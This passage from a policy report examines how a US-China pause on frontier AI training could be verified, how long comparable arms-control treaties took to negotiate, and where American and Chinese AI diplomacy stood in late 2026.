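Limits on research, such as those in the MIRI draft, matter more if small clusters can escape notice. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how compliance with these limits could be checked.

AI research can be hard to detect because some of it needs few chips. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. People may be easier to watch, since perhaps only tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher guesses that making the work illegal would reduce it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

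The paper lists 28 mechanisms: eight for secret projects, twelve for organisations that declare themselves, five for declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at exposing secret projects. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Inside declared companies, automated tools could review code for banned research and show inspectors only the suspicious parts.

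One of the more promising ideas is for inspectors to look for unfamiliar training methods on the large clusters they already monitor. A secret team might invent a better method on a few chips, but it would need many more chips to get the full benefit. This check would not stop a government that also had a large secret data centre.

Whistleblowing and interviews could start soon, while the checks on chip use need more research. But whistleblowing and interviews may not work for long, because companies are automating AI research, and a secret project run by AI systems would have few employees who could report it. Some of the mechanisms could also help a government persecute its critics, as Scher acknowledges. Compliance with research limits would probably depend more on fear of punishment than on a high chance of detection.

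### Why openness can make an agreement harder

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why countries so often build weapons that leave all of them poorer and no safer. An agreement to limit them would save everyone money, but each side needs enough information to be sure that the other is complying, and that information may also show where the other is weak or which targets to attack. If one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow, they cannot agree, even if both sincerely want to stop.

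One cited example is Iraq in the 1990s. While United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons, American intelligence agencies used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons years earlier, but its resistance to inspections persuaded other governments that it was still hiding them.

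Inspectors in a data centre could learn a model's weights, a company's training methods, or the layout of a site that their own government might later want to sabotage. The locations of many very large data centres are already public, so declaring those should reveal little, but declaring secret military computers would reveal more. The MIRI draft would bring chips together in monitored facilities, which would make them easier to inspect but also easier to bomb.

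The main reply is that computers can check one another without revealing what they contain. In the method Harack (2026) describes in *AI Verification*, both sides read the checking code in advance, the code runs on one side's private data, and the other side sees only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this method. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use it widely today for commercial models.

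Current chips protect private computations well enough for business, but not yet well enough for checks between great powers. Harack would not trust them to withstand a determined American or Chinese attack. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both countries would guard. A country would run its computations at home and hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. Later it would bring the data to the neutral site, where trusted machines would confirm that the data matched the fingerprints and test whether the work was allowed.

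AI Frontiers, in its plan for inspectors inside companies, replies more bluntly that the secrets leak anyway, through staff who change jobs, published research and spying. This is probably true of many research ideas. But governments and companies are trying to stop the leaks, and a president would struggle to explain to Congress why Chinese officials should read an American company's internal messages. If leaders became frightened enough, they might accept that loss of secrecy to start checks quickly. Otherwise, they would have to wait for better technology.

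Privacy-preserving checks can hide the contents of a computer from inspectors, but the inspectors still need to know that the computer exists. A government that considers the existence of a military cluster secret would therefore have a reason to refuse the checks.

### How long the tools would take

The published estimates assume that somebody pays for the work and starts promptly.

| Check | State in late 2026 | Estimated time |
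|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | In use for export controls | Almost immediate, according to MIRI |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | In use in other fields | Relatively little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Inspectors inside AI companies | Proposed | No new technology, according to AI Frontiers |
| Document checks, video and location signals | From established practice to prototypes | About a year for export controls, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
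| Full system of privacy-preserving checks | Demonstrations and designs | A few years, according to Harack |
| Monitors inside chips | Proposed | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread, according to Ansari |

If chip makers began work on internal monitors now, Ansari's figures imply that enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Expert estimates for such hardware, collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concludes that most plans for stopping dangerous AI depend on some technology that is far from ready.

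Most of the four years for spreading the monitors would go to replacing chips that companies have already bought. A software update could add location checks to some of these chips, and engineers could fit taps and sensors around others. Inspectors would have to watch the remaining chips in person, or owners would have to turn them off. Capping chip production, as some proposals would, could delay the replacement because there would be fewer new chips with built-in monitors.

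Checks on a pause that began in the next year or two would therefore depend mainly on people, records and simple equipment. These could be enough to police the largest sites if both governments accepted intrusive inspections. If the checks had to protect each side's secrets, the pause would need to wait for some of the later tools, or begin with weaker checks and improve them.

### What could start without a treaty

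Much of the early work needs no agreement between countries. The United States could try out checks through its export controls. In March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the government also set up a chip register and license private auditors, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few resources to do the work alone. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but they don't think even that would be enough.

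AI companies could let outside engineers test taps and sensors in a working data centre, and invite teams to try to defeat them. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants national AI institutes to work together on verification technology. Governments could protect whistleblowers now, which would help enforce domestic law whether or not a treaty followed.

Equipment that one country develops alone may not satisfy the other. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips. It would be hard to persuade Beijing that a location check Washington designed to enforce export controls is a neutral tool for arms control. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers published in November, therefore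 discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once leaders want to. For AI, that could mean a register of only the largest data centres and a small staff with experience inspecting some of them. The staff would gain practice, and engineers would learn which devices fail in a real building, before either government had to rely on the results.

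## How long have comparable agreements taken to negotiate?

The arms control treaties that most resemble a compute pause took between two and a half and thirteen years from the first formal talks to signature. In 2023 Oliver Guest estimated that, once both were alarmed, the United States and China would need about four years to sign an agreement on dangerous training runs. Four years is a reasonable middle estimate for talks that succeed. History is much less useful for estimating how often talks succeed, because researchers have mostly collected data on the ones that did.

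### Guest's four-year forecast

Guest started with the average negotiating times for five groups of past agreements and gave each group a weight.

| Group of agreements | Mean time (years) | Weight | Mean × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
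| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
| Total | | 100% | 4.54 |

The weighted mean is therefore about 4.5 years. The inspection agreements account for about two fifths of that total but carry only a fifth of the weight. The mean of the other four groups is 2.66 ÷ 0.8, or about 3.3 years.

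There is a good case for leaving out the inspection agreements. Countries made them to carry out a treaty they had already joined, and some were probably in no hurry. Guest also counted from the day a country joined the treaty to the day its inspection agreement took legal effect, which is later than signature. But this is the only group that is entirely about inspections, which would probably be the hardest part of a deal on AI. For the time to signature, 3.3 years still seems the better starting point.

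Guest then lowered the 4.5 years to four, mainly because frightened leaders would hurry, though they might also wait to learn which safety measures work before committing to any. Guest expected some help from better technology, such as language models that suggest compromises, and from work done in advance. But limits on AI are somewhat harder to check than limits on most nuclear weapons, and countries seem to have made fewer agreements since the Cold War ended. The four years include the gap between the alarm and the first formal session, which Guest expected to last only months.

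Guest was 90% confident that the true figure was between two and eight years. He imagined a roughly lognormal distribution, on which taking half as long as expected is about as likely as taking twice as long. On that distribution, the chance of signing an agreement is about one in four within three years and far below 1% within one year. These figures are more precise than the evidence supports. For example, the five groups overlap, since at least two of them include the SALT I agreement of 1972.

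The forecast also applies only if the two governments negotiate seriously, which Guest defined as both acting in good faith and wanting an agreement enough to eventually reach one, unless a catastrophe came first. Guest gave such talks a 40% chance, assuming alarm among officials and the public in both countries and determined campaigning. Guest defined determined campaigning as at least ten full-time-equivalent staff working mainly on this agreement, in a field willing to lose some credibility over it.

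The 40% rests on two guesses. The 60% for agreement among the United States and its allies reflects doubts that Western governments would trust China or accept limits on their own training runs. The 70% for serious talks with China mainly reflects the risk that the two sides could not agree on checks. If four years is the midpoint for serious talks, Guest's numbers imply about a 20% chance of a signature within four years of the alarm and 38% within eight.

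### The test ban treaty left out what was hardest to check

A United Nations commission brought five countries together in May 1955 to discuss ending nuclear tests, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Despite worldwide fear of radioactive fallout, the talks made little progress until the summer of 1958, when Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect a test. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the scientists' plan for 170 monitoring posts, which would detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened formal negotiations on 31 October 1958 and soon stopped testing.

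The scientists had not settled who would staff the posts, or who could order an inspection when instruments could not tell an explosion from an earthquake. The Americans insisted on visits to suspicious sites, and the Soviets wanted what amounted to a veto over them. American experts then produced new data suggesting that underground tests were much harder to identify than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data turned out to be misleading, but they reopened a technical question that had seemed nearly resolved.

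By the spring of 1960 the main issues left were how many inspections to allow and how long to suspend small underground tests. The leaders could have resolved both at a summit in Paris that May, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. The talks continued without much hope, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

The two sides kept bargaining over how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans came down from 20 to between eight and ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three at most. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

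The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for a treaty. In December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections, but the two sides kept arguing over how many to allow. On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev accepted a treaty that left out underground tests. Countries could detect explosions in the air, in space and under water from outside each other's borders, so they no longer needed to agree on inspections. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in 12 days, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August.

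The Americans had suggested this compromise in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but the two sides agreed to it only once both leaders gave up on the larger treaty. Burr and Montford judge that the smaller treaty protected public health but made it easier for the superpowers to go on developing weapons, because underground tests became routine. AI negotiators could similarly limit only the data centres that satellites can find. They could probably agree on this much faster, but developers would have a reason to move forbidden work to smaller sites.

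### The superpowers settled the core of two treaties in private

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The United States submitted a draft to an 18-nation committee in Geneva on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted its own five weeks later. The main obstacle was an American plan to share a nuclear force at sea with NATO allies. The Soviet government objected that this would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons.

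A year of public debate did not settle the matter. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the American and Soviet chairmen began private talks in the autumn of 1966 and had tentatively agreed on the central promises by the end of the year. By then the United States had largely lost interest in the shared force, so it gave up little by accepting a ban on transferring weapons.

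Satisfying the other countries took another year and a half. The United States spent months answering its allies' questions before the two superpowers submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then asked for a promise of disarmament, help with nuclear power and protection against nuclear threats. They also worried that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, so the United States offered in December 1967 to open its own civilian nuclear plants to inspectors. The treaty went through seven versions before sixty-two countries, including the two superpowers and Britain, signed it on 1 July 1968.

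SALT I, the first agreement to limit the superpowers' long-range nuclear weapons, also depended on a private channel. Talks were due to begin in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them until 17 November 1969. *Nixon and Arms Control* (Garrity and Mahan) explains that the Soviet Union wanted to limit only missile defences, where the American programme was more ambitious. The United States also wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force.

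The delegations met in Helsinki and Vienna for more than a year without resolving this. On 9 January 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's chief foreign policy adviser, secretly offered the Soviet ambassador a limit on missile defences tied to a freeze on new long-range land-based missiles. Neither the secretary of state nor the chief American negotiator knew about these conversations. The two governments announced the bargain on 20 May, and the delegations spent another year on the details. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a permanent treaty on missile defences and a separate five-year freeze on missile numbers on 26 May 1972.

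The two governments could count each other's missile silos by satellite, so they did not have to agree on inspectors. They also did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both went on to add thousands. A freeze on AI training would similarly require the United States and China to give up different things, so negotiators would probably have to pair it with a second concession and postpone limits on some dangerous activities.

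### Chemical weapons required inspections of private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the closest of these treaties to a compute pause. Many of the chemicals used to make poison gas are also used to make legal products, much as a data centre can use the same chips for permitted and forbidden work. Inspectors therefore needed access to private factories as well as military sites.

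The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 committed its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes separate talks between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1976 to 1980, which produced no treaty. In 1980 the Geneva disarmament conference set up a working group, but for four years its task was only to define the issues.

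In April 1984 the United States proposed a full text with mandatory challenge inspections, which would let one country demand a visit to a suspicious site in another. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union rejected the text immediately, but it became the basis for the talks. Negotiators kept a "rolling text" of what they had agreed and what they still disputed. The United Nations had meanwhile announced that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, which made the talks more urgent.

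The Soviet government accepted mandatory challenge inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention in August 1987, as Mikhail Gorbachev was improving relations with the West. American officials then began to worry about their own secret sites. The final text lets a country cover sensitive equipment during an inspection as long as it finds another way to show that it is complying. The chairman drafted a compromise on the remaining disputes in June 1992, and the conference adopted the treaty that September. Governments began signing it on 13 January 1993.

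The OPCW (2020), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, credits the agreement to better superpower relations and events such as Iraq's 1988 gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. The change in Soviet policy was probably more important, since the world had known from 1984 that Iraq was using gas and governments still took almost nine years to sign.

### The ozone talks began with a framework

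Governments can also sign general principles first and negotiate the limits afterwards. *The Post-Agreement Negotiation Process* (Spector and Korula, 1992) says this is common in environmental agreements because the science is uncertain and countries disagree about what is fair. AI also involves uncertain science and disagreement about fairness.

The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer took just over three years to negotiate, from a working group's first meeting in January 1982 to the signing in March 1985. The group met seven times, according to UNEP's *Facing a Distant Threat*, a speech by the head of the United Nations' environment agency. Governments had also tried to agree on limits for CFCs, chemicals that damage ozone, but each bloc favoured the kind of limit it already had. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community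 preferred a cap on production.

In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Formal talks on limits on CFCs opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986 and continued in Vienna in February and Geneva in April. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, nine and a half months after the first session. It helped that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had come to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes.

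The Montreal Protocol's first limits would only have halved the use of the main CFCs by 1998. Governments then tightened and extended them, and Widener Law's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists amendments in 1990, 1992, 1997 and 1999. A weak first agreement can be worth having if countries keep improving it. Scholefield and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI that combines measures that could start at once with a structure governments can adapt as research advances. But a framework with no limits would not stop any training runs while governments negotiated those limits.

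### The starting date changes the answer

People often cite the same treaties as evidence that negotiations are quick or that they are slow, because each of the five histories has at least two defensible starting dates. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, counts 12 years of negotiations, while a former British official writing for the FCDO (2022), Britain's foreign ministry, counts about 20.

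| Agreement | Time to signature, longer count | Time to signature, shorter count |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 8 years 3 months, from the first UN talks | 3 weeks, from the start of the Moscow talks |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6½ years, from a UN resolution calling for a treaty | 2 years 10 months, from the first American draft |
| SALT I | Almost 5 years, from a summit discussion in 1967 | 2½ years, from the first formal session |
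| Chemical Weapons Convention | Almost 21 years, from the promise of 1972 | Almost 9 years, from the American draft of 1984 |
| Montreal Protocol | 5 years 8 months, from the first ozone working group | 9½ months, from the first session on limits |

The five treaties took an average of about nine years by the longer counts and three by the shorter ones. An average of five hand-picked treaties is unreliable, but the gap between the two figures is large enough to matter for any forecast.

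The shorter negotiation times mostly leave out the time governments spent learning what the other side wanted and which checks might work. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and examined ten arms control treaties. In most cases, people had worked on definitions and verification methods for years or decades before the official talks. Researchers have started this work for AI, but the American and Chinese governments have not yet bargained over the results. Three years is therefore plausible only if the two governments do much of the preparation before the alarm or unusually quickly after it.

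### Failed talks are missing from the averages

For two of the five groups, Guest used data from *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli 2011), a study of 168 agreements. The study includes only agreements that governments reached, so its data have selection bias, meaning that the cases in the data differ systematically from the cases people want to know about.

Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group that wanted a copyright treaty for disabled people, compiled a list that also includes only successful negotiations, as the group acknowledges. Its results are more favourable, with most of the texts it examined taking less than four years and many less than two. It lists the Patent Law Treaty of 2000 as taking one to two years, although a United Nations agency had proposed such a treaty in 1983. The group counts from the second attempt, after governments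 had abandoned a more ambitious first one.

The Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for controlling atomic energy, would not appear in such data. Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first. It also refused to give up its veto over punishment for violations. Talks went on for about two years without an agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty is treated as a second attempt at the same problem, agreement could be said to have taken 22 years, counting from 1946.

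An AI agreement could fail over the same question of what must happen first. The United States might refuse to give up its lead until checks were working in China, and China might refuse those checks while the United States still had its lead.

Negotiators also failed for decades to ban all nuclear tests. They began in 1958 and had a text only in 1996. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose) describes the Doha round of world trade talks as still unfinished after more than a decade. A study of completed agreements would leave out Doha and count the Limited Test Ban Treaty as a success, even though negotiators settled for that treaty after failing to agree on a complete ban.

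The bias can be large. Suppose ten negotiations begin, four end in a treaty after an average of four years, and six never finish. The published average would be four years because it would leave out the six that never finished.

Guest avoids part of this problem by defining serious talks as ones that would eventually succeed. The four-year estimate then needs data only on successes, and the 40% estimate has to account for the risk of failure. Guest looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements come about, found none, and was more than 90% sure that nobody had published a good dataset. The 40% is therefore a personal judgement, not based on a historical average. It is the weaker of Guest's two estimates, and a reader who thinks the Baruch Plan is the best comparison would have reason to lower it a good deal.

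### What speeds talks up

Negotiations with fewer countries tend to be shorter, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks lasted longer when they involved more countries or countries from different regions. Yet in Guest's data, multilateral agreements took 2.9 years on average, while nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow took 3.4. Many of the multilateral agreements were presumably about easier subjects than the nuclear weapons of two rivals, so having few countries doesn't guarantee quick talks.

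A time limit may do more to shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) compared a random sample of agreements and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or with a short expected life. A government has less to lose from a bad bargain that will soon expire. The difference may partly arise because time-limited agreements cover easier subjects, but SALT I also fits the pattern, since the superpowers accepted a five-year freeze on missiles long before they could agree on permanent limits. Finke's proposed five-year halt on AI would probably be quicker to negotiate than the MIRI draft, which has no end date.

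A shared scare makes leaders more willing to compromise, but they still need terms they can agree on. The American and Soviet governments could sign a test ban nine and a half months after the Cuban crisis because a simple compromise was already available. The negotiators on chemical weapons had no such compromise. Events unrelated to the negotiations can also stop them, as the U-2 flight and the invasion of Czechoslovakia did, and a crisis over Taiwan could do the same to talks on AI.

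Being able to check compliance by existing means probably shortens negotiations more than any other factor. In both the partial test ban and SALT I, the superpowers settled for limits that they could monitor from a distance. They spent years arguing over the comprehensive test ban and the chemical weapons treaty, which both needed on-site inspections. The negotiating time for a pause that covered only very large data centres could therefore be closer to that of SALT I, while a pause that restricted small clusters and research would be closer to the chemical weapons treaty.

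Bennett found that negotiators do not need to trust each other, because they sign when a treaty serves their interests. But while arms control has worked well for weapons that were losing their military value, it has had mixed success with complex technologies that also have civilian uses. AI is one of these technologies, and its military value is rising. This is a reason to expect talks to take longer than Guest's averages, although sufficiently frightened governments might see their interests differently.

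### Two countries, two steps or everyone

Guest compared four ways of arranging talks on AI. In one, the two-step format, the United States and its main allies first agree informally on what they want, and then negotiate with China. Guest gave this format a 50% chance of being the most practical, and gave talks between only the United States and China a 30% chance. The main argument for including the allies is that China would not want to stop while a country such as Britain remained free to build advanced AI. If the allies proved hard to coordinate, Guest would favour leaving them out.

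The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best historical support for a version of the two-step format. The superpowers worked out the central promises in a few months, then dealt with allies and everyone else. But the order was different, because Washington negotiated with Moscow before settling its allies' doubts. That may have been quicker, since the allies were responding to an existing bargain, but it also meant they could still raise objections for months afterwards.

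Talks on AI would need to include Taiwan and the Netherlands early on, because the United States and China could not control the supply of chips without them. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state and would refuse to negotiate with it as one. An informal understanding between the United States and Taiwan before the talks with China might avoid that problem, though China could object to the understanding too.

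Guest's third format, a formal treaty among the American allies followed by another with China, would be slower because treaties usually take longer than informal agreements. In the fourth, other countries would lead a multilateral agreement and try to bring in the United States and China. Guest thought this unlikely to work, because smaller countries cannot force either one to join, and if the two wanted an agreement they would presumably make it themselves.

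A treaty open to every country from the start, as PauseAI wants, would have more legitimacy and leave fewer places for developers to move to. It would probably also take the longest to negotiate. Simonelli found that when an intergovernmental organisation makes the first proposal, talks last longer on security agreements but shorter on other subjects. If speed matters most, the first draft should come from one of the governments whose companies would have to stop.

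When only a few countries negotiate an agreement, the others may later refuse to join it. France and China rejected the Limited Test Ban Treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty was still worthwhile for its members because they had stopped most of the fallout. A single country that kept training frontier AI could undermine a pause far more, so the United States and China would have to start persuading or pressing other countries well before they signed.

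## How far have governments got in their talks on AI?

The United States and China have set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. Many more countries have met at AI summits and at the United Nations. None of these talks has produced a limit on AI training. At a summit in China in November 2026, President Trump repeated that he opposed global rules for AI.

### Summits and the United Nations

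| Where | Main results | United States and China | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU; a scientific report on AI risks | Both signed | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes; voluntary promises by 16 companies | The US joined the network, China did not | Only in the companies' promises |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 countries on inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed, the US refused | None |
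| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary declaration by 88 countries and organisations on spreading AI's benefits | Both signed | None |
| United Nations, since August 2025 | Scientific panel of 40 experts; yearly dialogue among governments | The US voted against the panel's members; China backs the process | None |

The Bletchley signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul, AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is the closest any summit text comes to limiting training. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has reached them, and no government enforces the promise.

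In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to work out shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris, which could have become the trigger for a conditional pause of the kind Scholefield and colleagues propose. The Paris statement set no such thresholds and dealt mostly with access, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain declined to sign it, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government thought the statement did too little about national security. The New Delhi statement had roughly three times as many signatories as the one from Bletchley, but by then the dangers of frontier models had become a minor subject.

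The UN panel reviews research but may not prescribe policy, and neither it nor the yearly dialogue covers military AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The UN process has no mandate to negotiate a pause, and the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, objects to the process.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened the only binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty requires each party to consider a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights. A government might apply this to facial recognition, for example, but the requirement does not cover the training of models, and China took no part in drafting the treaty.

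In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross. Governments are not close to meeting that deadline.

### Beijing in May, Washington in September

American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides announced no joint result. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

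Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, beef exports and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Trump and Xi did discuss AI, but only lightly, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, they agreed to talk about AI safety protocols.

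Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) published the view that the visit had given AI a more practical place in the two countries' strategic talks, and that cooperation had promising long-term prospects. The specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, thought the promise of the new channels was uncertain. Four months later, the two governments had still signed nothing on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

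The next talks on AI took place during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington. Chinese state media called them candid and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes them as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but this leaves out the earlier meeting in Geneva. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks for the United States and focused on creating a communication channel for incidents.

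*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists eight results of Xi Jinping's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. None limits AI development, but the seventh sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

The American version of the AI item, quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly the same but uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use this term. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but it could cause real trouble in a treaty, because a ban on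 what the White House calls super intelligence would cover every chatbot, while a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense would affect a handful of companies.

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that neither government has explained which incidents would justify using the channel. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the working-level arrangements were worthwhile. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw them as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

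The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that, at the White House, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted new curbs.

### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent set out what the United States wanted from the next meeting. It wanted the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, and to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also wanted "no illusions" about the two countries' differences. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

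Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi asked the two countries to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026; Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump's reason was that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews.

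News reports after the meeting described an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The news aggregator BigGo Finance traces the phrase to an interview Trump gave to NBC, in which he said that the two leaders had not yet defined "minimum" (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The phrase therefore expresses an attitude, which is fairly important given Trump's opposition to regulation, but it commits neither country to anything the other could check.

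Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). But he first said the understanding covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered only the launch of major operations. The first version would apply to a drone choosing a target, while the second would let the drone choose as long as a person had ordered the attack. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

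It is still broader than the Biden-Xi statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Reuters report does not mention any exchange of testing methods, which is the item on Bessent's agenda that matters most for a pause.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) lists the dates as 14 and 15 December and the themes as economic growth, cheap energy and innovation. Patrick reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026), that the Americans had cut back the G20's agenda. That may leave the two leaders more time together, but they also have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the future of their trade truce.

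### How many steps remain before a halt

Talks on AI could move towards a pause in six steps, each requiring more of governments than the last. The right-hand column shows where the United States and China stood on each step in early December 2026.

| Step | What the governments would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange views on the risks | Reached |
| Incident warnings | Alert each other when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does | Agreed in September; no published procedure |
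| Shared testing | Compare methods, then run the same tests | On the American agenda for November; no announced result |
| Declared compute | Report their chips and data centres to each other | Not on the announced agenda |
| Limits | Cap the size of training runs | Trump opposes global rules; China has not publicly proposed a cap |
| Halt | Stop all training above a threshold | Neither government has asked for it |

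The two countries have reached the first step and agreed in principle to the second. The military understanding is not part of this sequence because it restricts how armies use AI, and a country could follow it while training ever larger models.

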